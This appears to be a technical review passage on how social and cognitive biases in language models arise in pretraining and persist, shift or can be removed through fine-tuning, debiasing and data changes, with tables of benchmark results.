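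For some types of bias the range was much wider, reaching 19.4 points for physical appearance. Yahia and colleagues take this as a sign that an overall score can hide large differences. However, CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about appearance, so the range amounts to 14 pairs. The standard deviation across seeds was 5.9 points, the same as for the percentage of heads in 72 coin tosses. The result is therefore weak evidence that the seed affects appearance stereotypes more than others. Choosing a seed for its low bias score would not be a reliable remedy, because the seed with the score closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet.

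The choice of pretraining text made more difference. The team also scored 25 models with 1 billion parameters that had the same design and training length but different pretraining data. Their scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. The model with the lowest CrowS-Pairs score was trained on a small part of a web corpus that a classifier had selected as educational. The model trained on the unfiltered corpus scored 59.2%.

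But few of the effects were consistent. The same educational filter lowered the StereoSet score by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. Keeping only the 10% of documents that another quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 on another. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Each recipe had only one training run, so some of these differences may be chance. None of the recipes was designed to reduce bias. A later section covers attempts to do so.

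### Exchanging activations between base and post-trained models

A stable score could hide a change in how the model arrives at it. To check, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, which copies some of a network's internal values (its activations) from one run into another. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences of a pair and record its preference, the difference between their average log-probabilities per word piece.
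2. Add random noise to the input for the group word, such as "Italy", and record the preference again.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the activation at one word and one layer to its value from the clean run.
4. Calculate the share of the lost preference that returns: (restored − noisy) / (clean − noisy).

In OLMo 2, adding noise lowered the average preference on gender items from 0.241 to 0.145. Restoring the first layer's activation at the group word reversed 70% of that drop.

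The team then restored activations from the other version of each model, putting the base model's values into the post-trained one and vice versa. They did this for OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. At the group word in the first layer, this changed the recovered share by at most 0.024 compared with using the model's own activations. The preferences changed modestly after post-training, from a fall of 8.9% to a rise of 14.1% depending on the model and type of bias.

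Yahia and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the representations of bias formed in pretraining. That is probably right for these models, but the test was easy to pass because post-training had barely changed the weights. The median cosine similarity between matching weight matrices was between 0.987 and 0.9999, where 1 means that the matrices differ only in scale. Most representations would survive an exchange between networks that similar. The result would be more informative if the same test were also run on a behaviour that post-training did change, such as refusing harmful requests.

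### Limits of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet

Changes in a score are more informative than its distance from 50%, the value meant to indicate no overall preference. The untrained network in the table scored 20.7% on religion, although it had learned nothing about any religion. The likely cause is the adjustment for length. An untrained network gives every word piece roughly the same probability, and the score divides a sentence's log-probability by its length in bytes, so the sentence that splits into fewer, longer pieces is counted as the preferred one. By the end of training, the religion score had more than doubled to 44.1%, which still nominally indicates a slight preference *against* stereotypes.

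Some of the preference that StereoSet measures also has little to do with the group. In the OLMo 2 example above, noise on the group word removed only 40% of the preference (0.096 of 0.241). Across all the models and types of bias in the patching experiment, it removed between 29% and 85%. Some of the remainder may come from traces of the group word that the noise left, or from other words in the sentence that indicate the group. But much of it could reflect that one of the two contrasted words is more common. Capitalization could also affect the result, since one example that Yahia and colleagues give contrasts "asian" with "Hispanic".

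The score also does not measure how strong each preference is. A model that strongly prefers the stereotype in half of the pairs and the opposite just as strongly in the rest would get the ideal score of 50%.

Question-answering tests avoid some of these problems but have others. BBQ, a multiple-choice test, includes questions such as which of two people failed classes at school, when the text does not say. The two smaller OLMo 2 models strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training. The stereotyped answers are spread evenly over the letters, so a model with this preference can have a bias score near zero even if it clearly favours stereotypes on sentence pairs.

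### Exchanging the instruction data

Tracking one training run cannot separate the influence of the base model from that of the instruction data, because the run has only one of each. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated them by swapping the instruction data. They studied 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement known from human psychology, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a question shifts the answer. Only a few, such as stereotyping, concern social groups.

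The team fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Each model had originally been paired with one of the datasets. They trained each combination with three random seeds, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. For each bias, they compared answers to a neutral question with answers to a version designed to trigger the bias, and scaled the difference to lie between −1 and 1.

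Itzhak and colleagues tested whether bias scores were more similar among models with the same instruction data or among models with the same base model, to see which mattered more to the biases. They used the silhouette score, which is near 0 when the models in a group are no more alike than models from different groups, and 1 when the groups are perfectly separate.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
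|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Only the grouping by base model was statistically significant when the team used one average score per bias. When they used a separate score for each test scenario, both groupings were significant, with silhouette scores of 0.066 for the base model and 0.034 for the instruction data. The base model evidently mattered more, but neither factor explains much. Models with different bases were only 12% further apart than models with the same base, and models with different instruction data were only 4% further apart than those with the same data. Chance also had a noticeable effect. When the team retrained the models on their original data, scores averaged over three seeds correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the original instruction-tuned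 models.

The biases emerged with instruction tuning, but the base model influenced their direction. On one form of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5 went from −0.03 before instruction tuning to 0.50 afterwards, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. After the exchange of datasets, most models built on OLMo had negative scores and most built on T5 had positive ones. These results are quite different from the flat lines that Yahia and colleagues found, perhaps because one team scored answers and the other scored sentence probabilities.

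The base models also differed in architecture and size, so the experiment does not show that their pretraining text was responsible. Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping in other developers' fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, both with 7 billion weights. The result is therefore less likely to depend on LoRA or on the unusual pairing of OLMo and T5.

### Debiasing weights that work in both versions

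Another way to locate a bias is to remove it from the base model and see whether the same change works after instruction tuning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with BiasUnlearn in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*. BiasUnlearn trains a model to assign lower probability to stereotyped sentences and higher probability to their counterparts. A third part of the loss keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original. If the score for a type of bias falls below 50%, meaning the correction has overshot, the method swaps the two sets of sentences.

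Because the team used LoRA, training produced a separate set of weights that they could add to another model of the same shape. They trained these weights on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, then added them to the instruction-tuned versions.

| StereoSet score | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Instruction-tuned model with weights from the base model | 53.6% | 50.8% |
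| Instruction-tuned model debiased directly | 49.2% | 48.4% |

The transferred weights had little effect on other abilities. On MT-bench, which grades a model's replies in conversation, Mistral's score rose from 6.60 to 6.76 and Llama's fell from 7.83 to 7.71.

The first two rows are consistent with the stability that Yahia and colleagues found, and they come from models several times larger than those in their patching experiment. The transfer also shows that instruction tuning left the relevant parts of the network similar enough for a correction made on the base model to work on the tuned one. It does not show that the bias sits in particular weights, because a correction that pushes predictions towards the less stereotyped word might work in any closely related model, wherever the original preference came from.

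Liu and colleagues also used one part of StereoSet for training and another for testing, so the method may have partly learned the benchmark's style. Results on CrowS-Pairs, which they did not train on, reduce this concern. On its religion pairs, the Llama 3 base model's score fell from 74.3% to 52.4%.

### Dialect prejudice after human feedback

Sentence pairs that name a group can miss a bias that appears only when a text hints at the group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested for this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), using tweets in African American English and translations into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers asked a model what the writer was like and compared the probabilities it gave to adjectives such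 as "lazy" and "intelligent" for each version. They called the resulting associations covert stereotypes, as opposed to the overt ones that appear when a question names African Americans.

To see what human feedback does, they compared GPT-3, trained without it, with GPT-3.5, trained with it. They rated how favourable each model's top adjectives were, from −2 to 2. The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 for overt stereotypes but did not change significantly for covert ones (−1.15 to −1.03). Human feedback thus seemed to make the adjectives for a named group more favourable without affecting those for the dialect. The comparison covers only one pair of commercial models, which may have differed in other ways.

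The researchers also set up hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. Across the models, 68.7% of defendants were convicted when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, the models chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. The researchers derived these outcomes from the probabilities of single words such as "convicted", in a setting that no court would use. The newest model tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

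Two retests from 2026 found that the prejudice persists in newer models, though its size depends heavily on the test. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) measured the probabilities of adjectives for possible tenants, neighbours and roommates in ten open models. When the text was in African American English, negative adjectives were on average about 24% more probable for a neighbour and 22% for a roommate, but only 3% for a tenant. The average rose in nine of the ten models for neighbours and in all ten for roommates.

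These effects are small relative to the noise in the method. Replacing the dialect text with a trivial difference, such as liking red or liking blue, changed the probabilities only modestly less. For roommates, both "clean" and "dirty" became more probable, so the shift is not purely a negative stereotype. Abdullah and Orji included both base and instruction-tuned models but did not compare the same model before and after tuning, so their results cannot show the effect of post-training.

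Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three post-trained models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When a model rated each tweet separately, the standard English version usually got better ratings than the dialect version. The gap was widest for traits closely related to language, such as "articulation", where it was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. Most gaps grew when the two versions were presented together, as they might be when a model ranks job applicants. In DeepSeek-V3, the gaps grew by an average of 52%. Some other Llama models had smaller side-by-side gaps than the Llama model in the main comparison.

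In side-by-side ratings, naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gaps in two of the three models, which Kondapally and colleagues describe as contrary to the *Nature* study. The tests differ slightly, because the *Nature* study named a group of people rather than a dialect. Still, it would be unwise to assume that post-training has removed overt bias and left only covert bias.

### Does stability mean that bias must be fixed in pretraining?

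Yahia and colleagues infer from their results that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues say only that debiasing may benefit from such intervention.

The post-training that Yahia and colleagues observed was meant to make models follow instructions, give preferred answers and solve checkable tasks, not to reduce stereotypes. The stable scores therefore show only that ordinary post-training does not remove stereotypes as a side effect. They do not show that post-training cannot remove them. BiasUnlearn is a counterexample to that stronger claim, because it brought the StereoSet scores of finished, instruction-tuned models close to 50%. Liu and colleagues report that the method needs only a few hundred training steps, far fewer than a new pretraining run.

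Targeted training does not always reduce bias. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the two versions' scores shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. In side-by-side ratings, it grew for eight of the twelve traits. A correction that works on the format used in training can therefore fail on a closely related one.

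A less biased base model might not be enough. Liu and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will be essentially unbiased too, but they did not test this. They added their correction to models that were already instruction-tuned, and did not fine-tune a debiased base model to see whether the bias returned. Post-training can also introduce bias of its own. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite a study by Mire and colleagues of reward models, which score a model's answers during training with human feedback. These reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often scored them lower, which would steer a chat model away from the dialect.

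Most of the evidence for stability also consists of sentence probabilities rather than decisions. The experiment with Chilean surnames showed that a strong association need not affect decisions, and a model with balanced sentence scores may still treat people differently in a task. Experiments can test whether a bias from pretraining reaches a classifier's decisions by changing the pretrained model or the labelled data and then measuring those decisions.

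## Experiments that alter the pretrained model or the fine-tuning data

Bias that a fine-tuned classifier gets from its pretrained model is hard to distinguish from bias it gets from the labelled data, because the two often coincide. For example, surgeons are probably mostly men in both a web corpus and a collection of online biographies. Most text experiments that change one source and keep the other fixed used BERT or RoBERTa, encoders from 2018 and 2019 whose standard versions have little more than 100 million weights.

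### Changing RoBERTa before fine-tuning

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested what they called the bias transfer hypothesis, that stereotypes a language model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on particular tasks after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for two tasks.

One task was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, the team divided recall for biographies that had used "she" by recall for those that had used "he". The other task was to detect toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. The team compared the false positive rate for comments containing each of 50 identity terms with the overall rate.

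They also measured bias before fine-tuning. For occupations, they used the log-probability score from the hospital study, with sentences such as "She is a nurse". For identity terms, they had the model complete sentences about, say, a gay or Muslim person, and used another classifier to rate how negative the 20 most likely words were.

The team then altered the pretrained model in several ways. They skipped pretraining altogether and started from random weights. They added random noise to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input. For occupations, they also applied SentDebias, an existing method that finds the directions in which representations of gendered text differ and subtracts them:

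*ĥ* = *h* − γ Σⱼ ⟨*h*, *v*ⱼ⟩ *v*ⱼ

Here *h* is the original representation, the *v*ⱼ are the gender directions, and ⟨*h*, *v*ⱼ⟩ is how far *h* extends along each one. With γ = 1, the formula removes exactly the part of *h* that lies along these directions. The team tried values of γ up to 50.

The table shows how strongly each altered model's biases correlated with the ordinary model's across occupations or identity terms. A value of 1 means the two models had the same pattern of bias, and 0 means their patterns were unrelated.

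| Change to the pretrained model | Occupations, before fine-tuning | Occupations, after | Identity terms, before fine-tuning | Identity terms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |

In the top row, a network that was never trained on the pretraining corpus had almost the same pattern of occupation gaps as one that was. SentDebias reduced the bias of the pretrained model, but male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to have their occupation recognized.

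However, a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the gaps, so it would still be 1 if an intervention halved every gap. In the toxicity task, skipping pretraining or adding noise modestly reduced the median bias, but not the largest biases, such as the one against "gay". Skipping pretraining also lowered accuracy in that task from 94.3% to 67.4%, so the comparison is partly between a good classifier and a poor one.

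### How much the labelled data explain

In ordinary RoBERTa, bias before fine-tuning correlated with bias afterwards, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. This could mean that bias carries over, or just that the pretraining corpus and the labelled data reflect the same culture. Steed and colleagues used a regression to separate the two explanations. For occupations it was

log(recall ratio) = β₀ + β₁ · (pronoun bias before fine-tuning) + β₂ · (share of "she" biographies in the labelled data) + adjustments for the test sentence and the version of the model.

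The labelled data mattered much more. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the recall ratio. Reducing the pronoun bias by 0.3, about as much as debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%, opposite to the predicted direction. For toxicity, the false positive rate was 6.3% higher for each rise of ten percentage points in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic, and 3.7% higher for each one-standard-deviation rise in the model's negativity towards the term.

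The case against transfer is weaker for toxicity than for occupations. In the occupation task, the coefficient for pronoun bias in unmodified RoBERTa changed from 0.043 to −0.068 once the regression included the share of "she" biographies, as one would expect if the labelled data had produced the original correlation. In the toxicity task, including the share of toxic mentions left the coefficient for negativity almost unchanged (0.569 and 0.568), so the labelled data do not account for that correlation. The result was less clear for a second measure of bias in the pretrained model, whose coefficient fell from 0.399 to 0.292 and was no longer significant, but that test had only 50 data points.

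### Changing the labelled data

Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies. The gaps barely changed, and their pattern correlated at 0.94 with the original, although correcting the labelled data should help if those data matter most. The team points out that resampling does not change the wording of each biography. If women surgeons describe their work differently from men, for instance, equal numbers will not make their biographies equally easy to classify.

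They also filtered the toxicity data to remove the comments that mention identity terms. Together with the earlier results, this gives a small two-way experiment. The table again shows the correlation with the ordinary classifier's biases.

| | All comments kept | All comments with identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained RoBERTa | 1 (by definition) | 0.93 |
| Same network, no pretraining | 0.64 | 0.09 |

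The pattern disappeared only when the team removed both sources. The pretrained classifier marked the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and the researchers suspect that it would do so even if the word never appeared in the labelled data, because people often use it as an insult on the web. A few labelled comments containing the word were enough to give a network without pretraining the same biases.

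Either the pretrained model or the fine-tuning data could produce much of the bias without the other. When two sources supply the same bias, removing one has little effect, even if that source alone would have been enough to produce it. The small effect of debiasing RoBERTa therefore does not rule out that pretraining bias can reach a classifier.

### Proxy words

Three members of the same team proposed an explanation for why removing identity terms fails on pretrained models in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022). In pretraining, BERT sometimes has to predict a hidden identity term from the words around it, or those words from the term. They suspect that this ties the term to its usual neighbours, which can then act as proxies for it. A network without pretraining has no such ties. Suppose developers delete "gay" from the labelled comments but leave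 "homophobia" and "sexuality", which also appear mostly in toxic ones. Fine-tuning links these words to toxicity, and the classifier extends the link to "gay" when the word appears later.

To remove proxies as well, the team calculated how strongly each word *w* in the labelled data was associated with each identity term *a*:

nPMI(*w*, *a*) = ln[ *p*(*w*, *a*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*a*)) ] / −ln *p*(*w*, *a*)

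The score is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they always occur together. If *w* appears in 1% of comments, *a* in 0.5%, and both in 0.2%, the score is ln(40)/6.2, or about 0.59. The method, called D-Bias, masks the identity terms and every word whose score with any of them exceeds a threshold.

The table compares it with simpler kinds of masking. The first two columns give the average false positive rate across identity terms. The last column gives the typical difference in recall between men and women across occupations.

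| Words masked in the labelled data | False positives, template sentences | False positives, real comments | Occupation recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.31% | 3.55% | 0.145 |
| Identity terms | 7.69% | 3.44% | 0.103 |
| Random 30% of words | 7.72% | 4.87% | 0.110 |
| Identity terms and proxies | 1.81% | 1.69% | 0.088 |

In the toxicity task, masking the identity terms alone barely reduced false positives, while masking the proxies too cut them by half or more. Accuracy on real comments fell only from 98.4% to 98.1%. In the occupation task, masking identity terms reduced bias, but masking random words reduced it almost as much, so some of the improvement may have little to do with gender. Masking the proxies too reduced bias further but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

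These results fit the proxy explanation but don't prove it. The highest-scoring words for "gay" included slurs, "sucks" and "die", so masking them also removed ordinary evidence of abuse. Panda and colleagues did not try D-Bias on a network without pretraining. If their explanation is right, masking proxies should help much less there. The template sentences also exaggerate the problem. Unmodified BERT flagged nearly all the harmless templates containing "homosexual", but only 8.2% of the harmless real comments containing the word.

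### Debiasing that carries over to a new task

Earlier experiments supported a more hopeful conclusion about correcting a model before its final fine-tuning. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) first trained RoBERTa on one labelled task with a debiasing method. They then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the model on other data without debiasing.

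For hate speech, the first stage minimized

*L*(task) + α Σ φ(*w*, *x*)²,

where φ(*w*, *x*) is how much the prediction for text *x* changes when identity term *w* is removed, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The model thus learned to detect hate speech while relying less on the terms themselves. The data came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum.

The table gives the sum of differences in false positive rates across 25 identity terms, calculated the same way as FPED, so lower is better. In the first column, the two stages used different halves of the Gab data.

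| Training | Gab to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Gab to Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final fine-tuning only | 21.50 | 20.01 | 11.51 |
| Earlier task without debiasing, then fine-tuning | 17.67 | 14.00 | 8.26 |
| Earlier task with debiasing, then fine-tuning | 10.02 | 12.23 | 6.86 |
| Debiasing during the final fine-tuning | 4.82 | 4.20 | 3.80 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the effects of debiasing transfer. The effect was large when both stages used Gab data. When the stages used different datasets, the extra labelled training accounted for 77% of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on Gab and 70% on Stormfront. The remaining differences of 1.77 and 1.40 are small compared with the variation between training runs. Debiasing the final stage directly worked much better in all three cases, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not match it.

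Results on other tasks were mixed. For pronoun resolution, the model debiased during earlier training was less biased than one given the same training without debiasing, but more biased than one with no earlier training. On tweets in African American English, which the team assumed to be harmless, earlier debiasing raised accuracy from 78.8% to 81.2%, while debiasing in the final stage lowered it slightly.

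Freezing the debiased encoder, which might help preserve the correction, lowered the bias score on Gab from 12.23 to 7.82, but raised it on Stormfront and cut accuracy on the African American English tweets to 64.8%. The researchers suggest that a frozen encoder has less capacity to learn the task and relies on simple spurious cues instead.

These results conflict less with those of Steed and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. SentDebias edits general representations of gender before the model has learned any task, whereas Jin and colleagues debiased a model while it learned to make decisions very similar to those it would make later. Because their intervention was a form of fine-tuning, Steed and colleagues regard the results as broadly consistent with their own.

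### Why debiased models become biased again

A correction to the pretrained model may also wear off during fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024), Liu, Afshari and colleagues debiased BERT by training it further on text that balanced male and female words. They then fine-tuned it on datasets that varied in size and in the share of sentences about women.

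The debiased model scored 53.2% on StereoSet, where 50% indicates no overall preference. After fine-tuning on three tasks, it scored between 54.5% and 54.9%. With few fine-tuning examples, the score stayed close to the debiased model's. The researchers describe the debiased model's score as an approximate lower bound on the fine-tuned model's bias, provided the task data are biased. They stress that they observed this bound but did not prove it.

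They attribute the rise to forgetting: neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier as they train on something new. The attention heads (the parts of BERT that combine information from different words) that contributed most to gender bias changed between pretraining, debiasing and fine-tuning. To limit forgetting, they penalized moving successfully debiased heads away from their debiased values.

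On occupation prediction, the measured bias of the model's decisions was 0.018 for ordinary BERT, 0.013 after debiasing, and 0.003 after debiasing with the penalty. The StereoSet score was almost the same without the penalty (54.8%) as with it (54.7%), so the penalty did not make decisions less biased by preserving a low stereotype score. Accuracy fell from 72.2% for ordinary BERT to 66.1% with debiasing and the penalty. After a shorter period of debiasing, accuracy was 69.7%, but the bias was 0.011.

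The evidence that bias returns is modest. The StereoSet scores rose by less than two points, which is smaller than the range of almost three points across the ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds. Most of the evidence also comes from measuring sentence probabilities, whereas Steed and colleagues measured decisions.

### Evidence from images

Experiments on images have varied the amount and balance of fine-tuning data more systematically. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained an image-recognition network, ResNet50, to distinguish men from women, and pretrained comparison networks to recognize less gendered features, such as hats. They then fine-tuned every weight in each network on 1,024 photographs of faces to detect one of 11 other attributes, and compared false positive rates for women and men.

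The gender-trained network produced larger gaps for four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Pretraining had more influence when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the fine-tuning data and when it was harder to see than gender. The influence faded with more examples, and the choice of pretrained network stopped affecting the gap after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

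Changing the fine-tuning data often corrected the bias. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and a network pretrained with the MoCo method had a false positive rate 46 points higher for men. Raising the share of women to 30% in only the fine-tuning data reduced the gap to 27 points and left AUROC at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and AUROC was 0.85. When the researchers reweighted existing images to reach 40%, instead of adding new ones, the gap was 17 points.

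A similar change helped with objects that were scarce in pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned a network on 128 images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection of household objects. Its accuracy on Dollar Street was 8.4% after pretraining on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer regions, and 13.1% after pretraining on a more diverse collection. Doubling the Dollar Street share to 20% raised the ImageNet-pretrained network's accuracy to 21.7%, a larger gain than the more diverse pretraining gave.

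One likely reason rebalancing worked here but failed for biographies is that eye bags look much the same on men and women, so adding images of women directly weakens the spurious cue. Biographies of men and women can differ in many ways that remain even when there are equal numbers of each. The image experiments used only one type of network, so their thresholds of 512 and 4,096 examples do not apply directly to text.

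### Crossing two models with nineteen datasets

*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (Das, Guha and Semaan, 2025) reports a larger factorial experiment in Bengali. The team fine-tuned two encoders, mBERT (pretrained on 104 languages) and BanglaBERT (pretrained specifically on Bengali), on each of 19 datasets for judging whether a text is positive or negative. They then tested the 38 resulting classifiers on sentences that differed in the gender, religion or nationality they expressed.

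Some differences were large. One classifier gave the sentence "Water is an important element of the environment" a positivity score of 0.98 with the word for water common in Bangladesh, and 0.11 with the word common among Indian Bengalis. Of the classifiers, 61% gave significantly higher scores to male identities and 24% to female ones.

Das and colleagues conclude that bias emerges from the combination of model and dataset. For example, two datasets produced classifiers that favoured women when combined with mBERT and men when combined with BanglaBERT. Their published results cover 19 datasets and three kinds of identity, which gives 57 comparisons between the two encoders. Both encoders produced a significant bias in 37 of these, in the same direction in 25 and in opposite directions in 12. Chance alone would produce about 22 matches in direction, because most classifiers favoured male,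 Muslim and Bangladeshi identities.

The dataset is therefore a poor predictor of the direction of the bias. The reversals do not prove that the encoder determines the direction, because the team trained each combination only once and another random seed might also reverse it. With more than 10,000 explicit sentence pairs for each kind of identity, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. However, BanglaBERT produced fewer consistently biased classifiers than mBERT, which suggests that pretraining on the right language may help.

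### Larger models

Ideally, researchers would pretrain the same large language model on different corpora and then fine-tune each version on the same data. Itzhak and colleagues rejected this design as too costly and instead swapped instruction datasets between two existing models.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) re-examined the bias transfer hypothesis in Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They warn against concluding from the older work that bias in a pretrained model is harmless. They used sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They did this using both the model's probabilities for continuing the sentence and a multiple-choice prompt.

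The two sets of occupation biases correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. Using the same measure both times avoids a weakness of many earlier studies, but it also makes a high correlation more likely, because only the format changes while the weights and sentences stay the same. Again, the correlation does not reflect changes in the size of the bias. In Llama 3 70B, the correlation was 0.94, but the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% under prompting.

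Sivakumar and colleagues' most relevant comparison for fine-tuning is between base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. Occupation biases in the two versions correlated at 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B. The average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon. These results agree with the stability of stereotype scores across OLMo 2's training stages, and extend that finding to a larger model and a different test. They do not replicate the RoBERTa experiments, because Sivakumar and colleagues did not change the pretrained model or train a classifier for a specific task. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

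### When pretraining bias survives

The number of fine-tuning examples that bear on the bias in question could explain much of the disagreement. The occupation classifier had hundreds of thousands of biographies, far more than the few thousand images that were enough to override gender-biased pretraining, so it is unsurprising that changing RoBERTa beforehand made little difference. In the toxicity data, by contrast, "gay" appears in only about 0.5% of comments, or roughly 640. The pretrained model's associations with a term had more influence in that task, and they persisted when the labelled data never mentioned the term.

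Liu, Afshari and colleagues found that a correction made before fine-tuning lasts longest when little fine-tuning follows. The same reasoning explains this result, since fine-tuning on a small dataset preserves the pretrained model's bias or lack of bias.

To reduce a bias, the fine-tuning data must contain many examples that contradict it. Thousands of comments in which "gay" is mostly an insult will reinforce what the model learned from the web. Instruction data that rarely touch on a stereotype may leave it unchanged, which could be why instruction tuning changed the occupation biases of Mistral and Falcon so little.

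These experiments are a reason for a developer with a specific task to work on the labelled data first, and to check proxies as well as identity terms. Pretraining quality matters more for terms and groups that the labelled data hardly mention, but pretraining is also least reliable for anything rare in its corpus.

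## Why pretrained models learn rare phenomena poorly

The examples that could correct a bias are often rare in fine-tuning data, and models tend to do worse on many kinds of rare phenomena, including unusual sentence structures, little-known people and exceptions to a spurious cue. Much of the reason is that models have few examples to learn from, but they can learn some rare patterns from very few examples, or even none.

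### How little a rare pattern adds to the loss

By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the thousandth most common word appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. Rogers (2021) points out in *Changing the World by Changing the Data* that linguistic phenomena generally follow the same distribution, so most of them are rare.

Pretraining minimizes the average loss over all predicted words. If each prediction depends on exactly one pattern, the average is

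*L* = Σₖ *f*ₖ · *ℓ*ₖ,

where *f*ₖ is the share of predictions that depend on pattern *k* and *ℓ*ₖ is the average loss on them. Suppose a pattern occurs once per million words, and learning it would raise the probability of the right word from 1% to 50%. The loss on that word would fall from 4.6 to 0.7, but the average loss would fall by only 0.0000039. Reducing the loss from 0.8 to 0.7 on a pattern that affects every twentieth word lowers the average by 0.005, about 1,300 times as much. Common patterns therefore dominate each adjustment of the weights. If a batch has 100,000 words, about nine batches in ten will not contain the rare pattern at all, and the updates from those batches can undo some of what the network learned from the tenth.

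A large corpus partly makes up for this. RoBERTa's pretraining text has about 30 billion words, in which the pattern would appear about 30,000 times. But a fine-tuning dataset of 10,000 sentences, each 20 words long, has only 200,000 words, so the pattern would appear 0.2 times on average. If occurrences are independent, the chance that such a dataset has no example of the pattern is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. A model fine-tuned on a dataset with no examples would have to rely on what it learned in pretraining.

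### RoBERTa models trained on 1 million to 30 billion words

Yian Zhang and colleagues studied how much pretraining text a model needs to learn different skills. They tested the standard RoBERTa-base and 12 versions of RoBERTa pretrained on smaller corpora, three for each of four corpus sizes. They tested grammar with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a version made ungrammatical by one edit. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

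The table shows accuracy on six of the twelve phenomena, averaged over the three models of each size.

| Phenomenon | 1 million words | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 30 billion | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of determiner and noun ("these books") | 60.6% | 90.7% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| Irregular forms ("broken") | 78.1% | 88.4% | 92.2% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
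| Agreement of subject and verb | 53.2% | 77.5% | 84.2% | 89.5% | 91.9% | 90.9% |
| Questions and clauses with a moved phrase | 61.4% | 66.6% | 76.6% | 82.8% | 90.1% | 86.9% |
| Island effects | 49.3% | 50.6% | 62.0% | 66.5% | 80.7% | 84.9% |
| Quantifiers | 65.8% | 61.3% | 62.4% | 67.0% | 69.8% | 86.6% |

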